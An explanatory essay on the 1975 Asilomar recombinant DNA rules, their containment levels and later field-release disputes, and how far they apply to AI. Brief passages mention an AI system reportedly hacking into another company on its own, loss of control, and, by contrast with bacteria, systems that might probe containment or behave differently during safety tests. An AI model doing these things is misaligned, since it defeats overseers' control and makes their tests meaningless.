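# Laboratory Containment and Deployed AI: How Far the Asilomar Analogy Holds

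## What did the scientists at Asilomar fear, and why is AI compared with it?

The Asilomar conference was a four-day meeting in February 1975, near Monterey on the Californian coast, at which molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique that made genetic engineering possible. Some 150 people attended, mostly American scientists, along with some people from companies and government and 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The scientists feared that an organism altered in a laboratory might escape and spread disease. They chose to rely on containment, which means keeping a hazardous thing and its effects inside a bounded place while people work with it. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now often cite the meeting as a model. Others doubt that a lesson about microbes in laboratories has much relevance to software that people around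 the world use every day.

### Recombinant DNA and the SV40 experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has put together from more than one organism. The researcher uses an enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA, then joins it to a vector, a carrier that can enter a cell, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small piece of DNA that floats inside a bacterium). The vector takes the gene into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The joining turned out to be easier than biologists had expected. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, supplied a cutting enzyme to a group at Stanford. Two members of the group discovered that DNA cut with it could rejoin on its own. The enzyme left "sticky ends", which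 link up even when the fragments come from different organisms. By mid-1973 Boyer, Stanley Cohen and John Morrow were using plasmids to copy frog DNA inside bacteria.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which grows fast and tolerates a wide range of temperatures. It also lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K12, and most biologists believed that K12 had lost the ability to live outside the laboratory.

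The alarm began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that makes human cells in a culture dish cancerous, to carry genes into animal cells. Nobody knew what role viruses played in human cancer. While the group struggled to attach other genes to SV40, Berg suggested that Janet Mertz, a graduate student, put SV40 genes into *E. coli* K12 and see whether the bacteria took them up. According to the magazine Distillations, Mertz described the plan to the cancer researcher Robert Pollack during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in the summer of 1971. Word spread among microbiologists, who urged Berg to drop the experiment, and he did so early in 1972.

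The scientists feared a chain of events, none of them certain. A laboratory worker might pick up some of the altered bacteria. K12 might prove hardier than expected, or pass its new gene to the ordinary *E. coli* in the worker's gut. The gut bacteria, now carrying DNA from a tumour virus, could then multiply and spread to other people. Because microbes reproduce, whereas a chemical spill thins out as it spreads, a very small leak could be as bad as a large one. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Sydney Brenner, one of the meeting's organisers, who warned beforehand that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

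Inexperience made this worse. In an interview that Peterson cites, Norman Zinder, a senior microbiologist, recalled that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the routines that protect investigators from infection by the organisms they study. Sharing material was a related worry. Andrew Lewis, at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had made hybrids of SV40 and a human adenovirus, and in 1972 other scientists began to ask for samples. Scientific custom obliged him to send them once he had published. Lewis thought the hybrids were dangerous and wanted to supply only laboratories that could contain them safely, and the institute's director agreed that he should limit distribution.

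### The pause and the meeting

Scientists at a research conference in June 1973 took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers to hold off voluntarily on certain recombinant DNA experiments until the hazards had been assessed. Its members had very little data, but David Baltimore, who hosted their discussion at MIT, recalled that the simple scenarios they could write down frightened them enough (reproduced in Aidinoff and Kaiser, *We've Been Here Before*).

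The meeting in February 1975 had to decide whether the pause should end. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, heckled that nobody could even measure the risks, and thought that everyone should get on with their experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded the majority's agreement that most of the work should go ahead behind physical barriers and with weakened microbes, with stricter containment for experiments judged riskier. A short list of experiments had to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. In June 1976 the US government issued guidelines for federally funded research that drew heavily on these recommendations.

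The 1975 rules covered accidents during research and mostly left out two other subjects. The participants did not discuss biological weapons, which, as Cobb notes, the recent Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with. They also did not settle what should happen once the technique left the research laboratory. Berg and colleagues warned that "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and asked for more research before anyone attempted it.

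### How the comparison reached AI

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025) that the Asilomar meeting has become a "mythical sort of event" which people invoke in all sorts of ways. Comparisons with AI began early. Katja Grace wrote a long study of the conference as a case of people acting on a risk in advance. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the parallels Grace drew with AI included the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, took AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference ground, where they wrote 23 voluntary principles. Six years later the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*,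 point out that this reversed the original order, in which the pause came first and gave the experts time to meet.

The comparison returned in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, Choe reported in *Sounding an AI Alarm* for the Associated Press. On 5 October a reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) urged AI companies to hold a meeting like Asilomar and model their safety rules on its principles. Later that month, in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked on NPR, the American public radio network, whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. The segment described the slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does.

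These appeals draw on different parts of Asilomar. The radio segment was about the pause, which raises the question of whether rivals can stop together. Other writers want containment. The computer scientist Crowcroft, in *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, likens AI to recombinant DNA in bacteria and calls it "too dangerous to let loose". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the tiered containment rules with decades of research "without a single documented public health incident". That argument is weaker than it looks, because there could also have been no incidents if the hazard was small all along. Berg and colleagues acknowledged in 1975 that many of the dangers might prove less serious than they suspected, and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes many of the imagined horrors as exaggerated.

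### What there is to contain in AI

Whether containment could work for AI depends on what an AI model is and where people run it. Developers train a modern model rather than writing it line by line. They pass enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units and adjust the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers.

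A company usually works with a new model for some time before the public sees it. Internal use means training, testing or running a model inside the company that built it, before or without a public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that developers would first use their most advanced systems internally, on tasks such as AI research, perhaps with different safeguards and permissions from the versions that customers get.

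Developers can then release a model in two ways. Outsiders use a hosted model over a network while its weights stay on servers the provider controls, so the provider can watch for abuse and switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

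An agent is an AI system that acts through tools and accounts, over many steps, with little supervision. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent sends the email or runs the program itself, which leaves people less time to step in before a mistake does harm. Agents can run on hosted or open-weight models, and a company can use them internally long before it sells them.

A bacterium has to get out of the laboratory before it can infect anyone outside, so for Berg's colleagues, containing the organism and containing its effects were nearly the same task. An AI company can keep a hosted model's weights on locked servers while the model's answers and actions reach people on every continent, so securing the weights does not contain the model's effects.

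### Accidents, misuse and structural effects

By 2019 most writers on AI risk divided its harmful effects into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm with AI, as when a fraudster uses a faked voice recording. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories leave out what they called structural risk, in which the technology alters the incentives that everyone faces. Both categories concern the last step before the harm and a single person, such as the fraudster or a careless engineer, who could have prevented it by behaving better. When the risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour may leave the danger about the same.

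Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI improved the tracking of submarines and missiles, a nuclear power might doubt that its deterrent would survive a first strike and be tempted to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

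The three kinds overlap. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that better engineering alone would not have removed the risk, even though the crash looks like a plain accident. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was said to be considering cutting the project.

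Bengio and colleagues divide the risks similarly, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two match misuse and accidents fairly closely. Malfunctions range from invented facts to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks match structural risk less closely. Bengio and colleagues define them as risks that result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society, and their two main examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Structural risk includes those effects and also the competitive pressure that can contribute to an accident or a war.

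Of the three kinds, the rules of 1975 addressed only accidents, and only those that began in a laboratory.

### The objection

Critics of the comparison argue that the scientists at Asilomar dealt with escape from a laboratory, whereas AI does its harm in use. A biologist could learn what a gene does without the bacterium leaving the flask, so containment made the work slower and more expensive but did not defeat its purpose. An AI company makes money by giving customers access to its model. If the harm comes from what customers do with the model, or from what it does for them, then containment strict enough to prevent the harm would also prevent customers from using the product.

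The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser come close to this argument. They argue that self-policing by researchers has rarely if ever been enough once technologies move "beyond controlled laboratory settings". Their examples include the lie detector and facial recognition, which police forces and employers adopted far faster than anyone checked them. But they do not ask whether physical or technical barriers could work. Blue and Hogan object instead that the Asilomar model is undemocratic, because it lets the people who develop a technology define what counts as a risk. Harvard International Review stresses that academic scientists led the work of the 1970s, while private companies build most AI. Either objection could be right even if AI were as easy to contain as bacteria in a laboratory.

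The objection rests on a claim about biology and a claim about AI, and both are weaker than they sound. Engineered organisms did leave the laboratory, as the participants of 1975 foresaw, and biologists later had to work out what safety meant for a crop in a field. AI sometimes causes harm before it reaches customers. Choe reported that OpenAI said in July 2026 that one of its AI systems had hacked into another company on its own, and some of that year's incidents began in developers' own training and testing.

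The objection also has more force against some harms than others. It is weakest for an accident during internal use, which is much like the one that worried Berg's critics. It is strongest for structural effects, where it is hard to say what a barrier would surround. For example, Bengio and colleagues report early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Even perfect security for a company's model weights would not change that.

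## How was containment meant to work?

Berg and colleagues based the 1975 rules on two principles: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. A biologist planning an experiment would therefore choose the bacterium, the vector and the type of laboratory along with the scientific question. A harmless experiment would need little more than clean habits, while a dangerous one might need a sealed room with its own air supply. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the participants almost unanimously accepted that every experiment needed both physical and biological containment. They argued much more about how risky particular experiments were.

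Containment was meant to match the risk, but nobody knew what the risk was. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of it would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They proposed to start with strict protection and adjust it as evidence came in. Their scale had four levels, a format Anthropic later borrowed loosely for its AI Safety Levels.

### The four levels of 1975

Physical containment means barriers and procedures around the hazard, such as safety cabinets, filters, air locks and restricted entry. Many of the precautions kept microbes from getting into laboratory workers. Biologists still sometimes drew up liquids by sucking on a glass pipette, and could swallow some. Blending a culture, or breaking its cells open with sound waves, produces an aerosol of fine droplets that people can inhale. A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated workspace that keeps these droplets away from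 the worker. A room at negative pressure has lower air pressure than the space outside, so air flows in when somebody opens the door.

| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; plugged or mechanical pipettes; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
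| Low | A new type of organism, but probably no more infectious or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals; purified, non-toxic genes with known functions |
| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological damage | Safety cabinets for transfers; gloves; filters on vacuum lines; negative pressure; weakened hosts and vectors | Genes from animal viruses; random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals |
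| High | Possibly severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste; hosts and vectors that have passed rigorous tests | The more virulent cases of work with disease-causing organisms |

An unknown risk could raise the containment level for an experiment as much as a known danger. Researchers often cut up an animal's whole DNA and cloned the pieces without knowing what they contained. Berg and colleagues assigned this work to the moderate level when the DNA came from mammals or birds, because it was more likely than frog DNA to carry a virus that could infect people. Once a researcher had identified a piece and found it harmless, work on it could move to a lower level.

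The experiments that Berg and colleagues deferred fell outside this scale because they thought no existing laboratory or weakened microbe could contain the results well enough. They limited cultures that could make harmful products to 10 litres because they considered large experiments riskier than small ones of the same kind.

### Weakening the organism

Physical barriers depend on people using them properly, and Berg and colleagues wrote that even stringent ones could reduce the chance of spread but not eliminate it. Biological containment means weakening the organism or its DNA carrier so that it cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. It therefore still works after an accident such as a dropped flask. Berg and colleagues ranked it as the most significant contribution to limiting the spread of recombinant DNA.

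The host has to be fastidious, meaning that it can grow only in conditions not found in nature, and the vector has to be unable to move into other organisms. The second condition is needed because a dying bacterium can pass its plasmid to a healthy neighbour, and the foreign gene then outlives the cell that carried it out of the laboratory. This mattered for *E. coli* K12, as Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, because the strain did not usually settle in a healthy gut but stayed alive while passing through, which gave its plasmids time to move.

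Bacteria can pass plasmids to each other by conjugation, a kind of mating between cells. The rules Singer described required researchers to use plasmids that could not start conjugation themselves. Such a plasmid could still spread if its host first picked up a second plasmid that could start conjugation and carry the engineered one into a third cell. Singer reported that this was usually too rare to detect in laboratory conditions resembling nature. K12 might do better in the guts of people who were taking antibiotics or had certain digestive conditions, so they were advised to stay away from the work until the condition had passed.

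Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers rigorously test weakened hosts and vectors before relying on them, because biologists knew little about how laboratory bacteria fared outside the lab and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists did not usually do such experiments, so they would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

### How chi-1776 was disabled

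Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, set out to disable K12. His strain chi-1776 carried a set of mutations. *Modified Microorganisms and Method of Preparing and Using Same* (Curtiss, 1990), a patent that goes back to an application of September 1976, describes them one by one.

The strain could not make diaminopimelic acid, which it needed for the rigid layer of its cell wall. Curtiss wrote that this substance is not found in nature, so the bacterium depended on researchers to add it to the growth medium. The strain could also no longer make colanic acid, a sugary material that coats the cell. With both defects, an escaped cell that tried to grow would burst in almost any environment.

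It also needed thymine or the related compound thymidine to make DNA. Without either, the cell died and its DNA broke down. This was useful because it destroyed the foreign gene as well as its host.

Both dependencies killed active cells fastest, and a starved, idle cell might last much longer. Curtiss therefore added vulnerabilities that did not depend on the cell's activity. Bile would kill the strain in the intestine, and detergents would kill it in sewage. It could not repair damage from ultraviolet light, so sunlight was also dangerous to it. Changes to its outer membrane made it worse at mating with other bacteria, and it resisted several viruses that might have carried its genes to them.

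Bacteria can regain a lost function through a new mutation. To prevent this, Curtiss deleted whole stretches of DNA where possible, or disabled the same function twice. If one cell in a million mutates in a way that repairs a given defect, and such repairs happen independently, only one in a trillion will repair two defects at once.

By Curtiss's own account, the strain was imperfect. Thymine is fairly common in nature, so an escaped cell might find some. He designed later strains to need thymidine, which is probably scarcer, and wrote that one of them, chi-1976, offered "a vast improvement in safety" over the original thymine mutation.

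### The Guidelines of 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded a large share of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules in June 1976. It kept four levels of physical containment and named them P1 to P4. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) described them with floor plans and prices. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches, which the public could enter. At P2, staff restricted entry during experiments and used safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of aerosol. A P3 laboratory had controlled entrances and inward airflow, and nobody worked with open vessels on the bench. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compared the whole P3 room to a giant hood.

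A P4 laboratory occupied a separate building or a completely isolated part of one. Researchers worked through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets and showered on the way out. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) estimated that a facility with two small laboratory rooms would cost about $750,000 and that fewer than 30 sites in the country could qualify. The NIH counted this scarcity as a safety benefit because it would limit the number of high-risk experiments.

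NIH graded biological containment separately. For systems based on *E. coli* K12 there were three levels:

- EK1 was standard K12 with a plasmid or virus that did not readily spread.
- EK2 was a genetically weakened system that had passed laboratory tests of survival and transmission.
- EK3 was an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had also confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

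The EK2 test limited how many host cells could keep a cloned piece of DNA going, either by surviving or by passing it to another cell. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later edition of the Guidelines, sets the limit at one in 100 million under laboratory conditions that imitate the natural environment. NIH certified a host together with its vector, and a researcher who changed either had to submit new data. By January 1977, Singer reported, chi-1776 had qualified as EK2 with either of two plasmids. Curtiss was himself on the committee that advised NIH on these decisions.

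Every permitted experiment then received a physical and a biological containment level. These are some of the pairings Singer listed for experiments with *E. coli* in which researchers cloned random DNA fragments or, in the last row, viral genes.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |
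| Most cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

The last two rows show that NIH treated the two kinds of barrier as partly interchangeable. A laboratory could make up for a less secure building with a weaker bacterium. Purifying a harmless piece of DNA to 99% also let a researcher relax one barrier or the other. For bird DNA, the requirement fell from P3 with EK2 to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Researchers had less choice in practice because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so work with random fragments of primate DNA required a P4 laboratory.

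NIH also prohibited a list of experiments, longer than the one from Asilomar. Singer accepted that P4 and a high level of biological containment together could essentially contain the organisms in question. She explained that NIH ruled the experiments out anyway because, although containment was unlikely to fail, the damage would be so great if it did.

The original rules bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), though other federal agencies later adopted them for the work they funded. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their funding, but private companies could ignore them. Talbot counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977, none of which reached the floor of either house, so no national law extended the rules to industry, though some states and cities passed their own. Where those did not apply, compliance outside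 the funded laboratories was voluntary, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that others did follow the guidelines.

Required containment levels soon came down, in keeping with the principle of matching containment to risk. Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the requirements for most experiments and exempted others. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. This record is better evidence that the organisms were safe than that the barriers worked.

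### Counting the survivors

One survivor in 100 million sounds like almost none, but bacteria come in very large numbers. Suppose a researcher spills one millilitre of a dense culture, containing about a billion cells (10⁹). If the strain only just meets the EK2 limit, the number of cells that keep the foreign DNA going is:

10⁹ cells × 10⁻⁸ = 10 cells

Ten litres is 10,000 times as much, or 10¹³ cells. If all of it escapes:

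10¹³ cells × 10⁻⁸ = 100,000 cells

The bacterium is equally weak in a small culture and a large one, but the EK2 limit restricts the survival rate, while the danger depends on the number of survivors. That is a good reason to restrict the size of a culture as well as the strain. Berg and colleagues gave no derivation for the figure of 10 litres, and the danger does not change sharply at that volume, since nine litres would still leave 90,000 survivors.

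Most accidents would be much smaller. Singer had in mind a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria, the amount a worker might swallow. For 1,000 cells, the expected number of survivors is 10⁻⁵, so about one such accident in 100,000 would leave any survivors. An EK2 strain is therefore almost enough on its own for routine accidents, but researchers still need the cabinet and the disinfectant for a spilled flask.

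The eventual harm depends heavily on what happens after the first surviving cells get out. They have not yet infected anybody, and they may all die the next day. But if ten of them found somewhere to grow, they would need only about 27 doublings to become a billion again.

### Harm as a chain of events

For one cell, the chance of harm is a product:

chance of escape × chance of survival after escape × chance of spread after survival × chance of injury after spread

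If any of these factors is zero, there is no harm. If all of them are small, their product is tiny, so several imperfect barriers can together work as well as one very good barrier. Reducing any one factor tenfold reduces the overall risk tenfold, which is why it is sensible to use a weaker bacterium in place of a stronger room.

In its draft statement, the National Institutes of Health worked through a longer version for an imaginary low-risk experiment. It assumed that foreign genes were present, then put the chance of escape at 1 in 100, of survival at 1 in 10,000 and of becoming established somewhere at 1 in a million. Nobody knew how likely the organism would then be to come into contact with other living things, or to produce enough of a harmful protein to injure them, so the calculation treated these later steps as certain. Multiplying the probabilities gave a one in a trillion chance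 of harm.

The draft statement added that this figure "needs to be compared with the number of organisms grown", but it did not do the calculation. At a billion cells per millilitre, one litre contains a trillion cells, so a chance of one in a trillion per cell gives an expected one harmful event per litre. The true figure was surely much lower, because the later steps were far from certain. If there were four of them and each had a one in ten chance, the expected number would fall to one per 10,000 litres. The result depends mostly on the chances of these later steps, which nobody could estimate.

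Engineered bacteria seemed unlikely to spread, because evolution has made wild bacteria efficient and a foreign gene is usually a burden. The National Institutes of Health imagined an engineered strain that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one generation an hour, the strain would be down to one cell in a million. But some genes could help their host, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance in a patient taking the drug, or a gene that let the bacterium feed on something its competitors could not use.

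### What the calculation took for granted

These calculations depend on assumptions about laboratories and bacteria. The comparison with AI holds only as far as those assumptions also fit AI systems.

Containment requires **a known boundary**, so that people can tell inside from outside. In a laboratory the boundary is a cabinet, a door or a worker's skin, and there was some evidence that biologists had drawn it in the right place. The National Institutes of Health cited an analysis of 36 outbreaks that began in laboratories between 1925 and 1975, with more than 1,000 infections. Everyone infected had been in the building and had some association with the laboratory, even though most of the outbreaks happened where nobody had made a real effort to control contaminated air and waste. But the analysis covers only reported outbreaks of natural diseases, and an engineered microbe might behave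 differently.

Keeping bacteria inside the laboratory was all the more important because escapes were hard to detect. A detector can pick up a radiation leak, but there was no simple, general way to tell an escaped bacterium from its natural relatives. If the bacterium caused cancer, the first sign might come years later, and by then ending the experiments would not keep it from spreading.

Containment relied on the hazard being a physical object. To leave a laboratory, a bacterium has to travel through the air, down a drain or on somebody's hands, so a filter can stop it or heat can kill it first. Berg and colleagues treated DNA itself the same way, and recommended that researchers chemically inactivate it before disposal. Researchers could contain the hazard and still share the benefit, which was what they learned. They could publish a gene's sequence and explain how they had cloned it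 while the bacteria stayed in the laboratory.

The chance of an escape is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. Multiplying failure rates measured separately for each barrier can give the wrong answer if the barriers don't fail independently. For example, if one culture in 10,000 were contaminated with a hardy strain that had picked up the engineered plasmid, and one in 100 of that strain's cells could survive outside, these contaminants alone would give an average survival rate of one in a million across many cultures. That is 100 times the EK2 limit, even if chi-1776 is as weak as certified. A careless laboratory is also more likely both to contaminate its cultures and to spill them, so the physical and biological barriers would tend to fail together.

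The foreign gene can also weaken a barrier by making the host hardier, so a survival rate measured with one piece of DNA may be wrong for another. All the cells in a clone carry the same gene, so a litre of culture is probably either harmless throughout or dangerous in every cell. An average of one harmful event per litre could therefore mean that most cultures do no harm while a few do a great deal.

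Bacteria mutate and evolve, and Curtiss took precautions against that. But because mutations happen by chance, he could expect two defects to be much safer than one, and researchers could learn something about survival in a sewer from a test in a flask. Chi-1776 could not plan an escape by searching for weaknesses in its containment or waiting until the staff had left. It also could not recognise a safety test and hold back until the test was over. If it could have, a laboratory survival rate of one in 100 million would have been very little help to NIH in predicting what the strain would do outside.

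## What did biologists do when engineered organisms were meant to leave the laboratory?

Chi-1776 was safe because it died outdoors, but an organism meant to protect a crop or break down spilled oil has to survive there, at least for a while. The scientists at Asilomar left almost no guidance on how to safely put an engineered organism into the open environment on purpose, which is called deliberate release.

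### What Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew many participants were worried about biological warfare but expected the subject to provoke an alarmist reaction. They cited the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as their reason, but this turned out to be a poor one because the convention had no inspections and the Soviet Union, a signatory, went on to run a large secret weapons programme.

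Large-scale use got slightly more attention. Berg and colleagues warned about it and listed what biologists needed to find out first, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive in different natural settings. They did not suggest how to run an outdoor trial or who should decide when the answers were good enough.

Scholars have criticised this narrowness ever since. In *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists reduced the question to the risk they knew best, an accidental escape. They left aside who would own engineered crops, what the crops would do to farmers and other species, and whether people wanted them. Those questions came back once companies began to sell genetically modified crops. Protesters destroyed research plots, some countries restricted American imports, and the dispute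 went to the World Trade Organization. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, said the meeting was about "the means, not the ends". In *Spineless Again*, from the campaigners at Biosafety Now, another historian, Susan Wright, calls the meeting "inherently political" because it was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would write voluntary rules.

The guest list gives the critics some support. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, records that Berg settled the invitations himself and that the scientists came as experts, with no organisations represented. But Jasanoff and her co-authors go too far when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion, since the 10-litre limit addressed that difference. Blue and Hogan report that Berg thought the meeting worked because its narrow agenda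 kept the scientists to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He may well have been right about the laboratory. Molecular biologists could agree on rules for flasks and air locks in four days, but they probably could not have settled the future of farming in that time.

### The frost-preventing bacteria

Drug companies could mostly keep to the containment model. Engineered microbes made human insulin inside closed fermentation vats, and only the insulin was sold (Baskin, 1987, *Testing The Future*). In farming and pollution control, the organism itself was often the product.

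The first big test of deliberate release involved *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves and makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Without something to start the ice, water on a plant can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on young plants to take up space that frost-causing bacteria would otherwise occupy. The scientists had added no foreign gene, and similar mutants occur in nature.

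Biologists whose university received NIH funding for recombinant DNA research needed the agency's permission. The D.C. Circuit recounted the history of NIH's policy in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The 1976 Guidelines banned deliberate release. NIH's director thought release was not yet feasible and stressed that any later reconsideration of the ban should put environmental effects first. In December 1978 NIH gave the director power to make exceptions for experiments that posed no significant risk to health or the environment. He suggested that NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee might draw up clearer standards for these decisions, but no standards followed.

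The director approved a trial of corn from Stanford in 1981 and one of tomato and tobacco plants from Cornell in April 1983. Neither went ahead, for practical reasons, so ice-minus became the next candidate. Lindow and Panopoulos had applied in September 1982 to treat crops at six sites. The committee backed them by seven to five, with two abstentions. Members worried about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The director delayed his decision. The scientists reduced the proposal to one site, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved it in June 1983.

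That September three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before taking them. Their best-known campaigner was Jeremy Rifkin, head of the Foundation on Economic Trends. On 18 May 1984, a week before the Berkeley experiment was due to start, a judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release. In 1985 the appeals court upheld the order against the experiment but lifted the wider ban.

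The judges found that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria were dangerous, though they did not find that the bacteria were. The only record that anyone had considered the bacteria spreading was one sentence in the committee's minutes, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the application. According to that sentence, wind or insects might carry some bacteria away, but few would arrive alive and natural processes would limit their survival. This would have been a reasonable answer for a laboratory, because it covers the chances of escape and survival. The D.C. Circuit also wanted to know what could happen next, including what the survivors might do to the places they reached.

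Meanwhile Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a company in Oakland, was trying to test similar bacteria under the name Frostban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1985) announced permits for small field tests in November 1985. A federal court ruled in March 1986 that the agency had complied with pesticide law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). But residents near the proposed sites objected, and AGS made matters worse by inoculating trees with the bacteria on a rooftop patio at its headquarters before it had permission to test them outdoors.

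The test finally took place at Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987. Vandals had broken in hours earlier and uprooted most of the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*, but the company went ahead. An AGS scientist in a protective suit and respirator sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants with a garden sprayer while EPA staff ran more than 60 vacuum pumps to sample the air. Five days later, Lindow planted 2,000 treated potato tubers and 2,000 untreated ones near Tulelake. The dates and numbers appear in *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, which the congressional Office of Technology Assessment compiled in 1988.

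Baskin reported that no problems had appeared by the end of the Brentwood test, and that treated plants taken back to the laboratory survived temperatures several degrees lower than untreated ones. The results were encouraging for Frostban but provided little evidence about engineered microbes in general. Almost everyone already thought the frost bacteria were harmless, and an industry official told Baskin that the first outdoor test of a microbe with a foreign gene would matter more. AGS hoped to be selling Frostban by 1990, but it never sold the product.

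### Safeguards that could go outdoors

Biologists could still use some biological containment for engineered organisms meant to leave the laboratory. Some looked for weaknesses that would take effect only after the organism had done its job.

Mycogen, a San Diego company, gave bacteria a gene for an insect-killing toxin, grew them in large numbers and killed them before spraying them. The dead cells protected the toxin from sunlight and could not reproduce. Mycogen's president told Baskin that this was "a technical solution to what is basically a social problem". Another company worked with a bacterium that could live only in the vessels that carry sap through a plant.

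EPA researchers in Florida designed a plasmid that would destroy its own useful gene, which let a bacterium break down the toxic chemical 3-chlorobenzoic acid. The plasmid also carried genes for two enzymes, one that cut up the useful gene and one that protected it from being cut. The bacterium made the protective enzyme only while the acid was present. Once the bacterium had used up the acid, the protective enzyme disappeared and the cutting enzyme destroyed the gene. A mutation in the cutting enzyme could have disabled this safeguard. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no imminent plans to field test such microbes.

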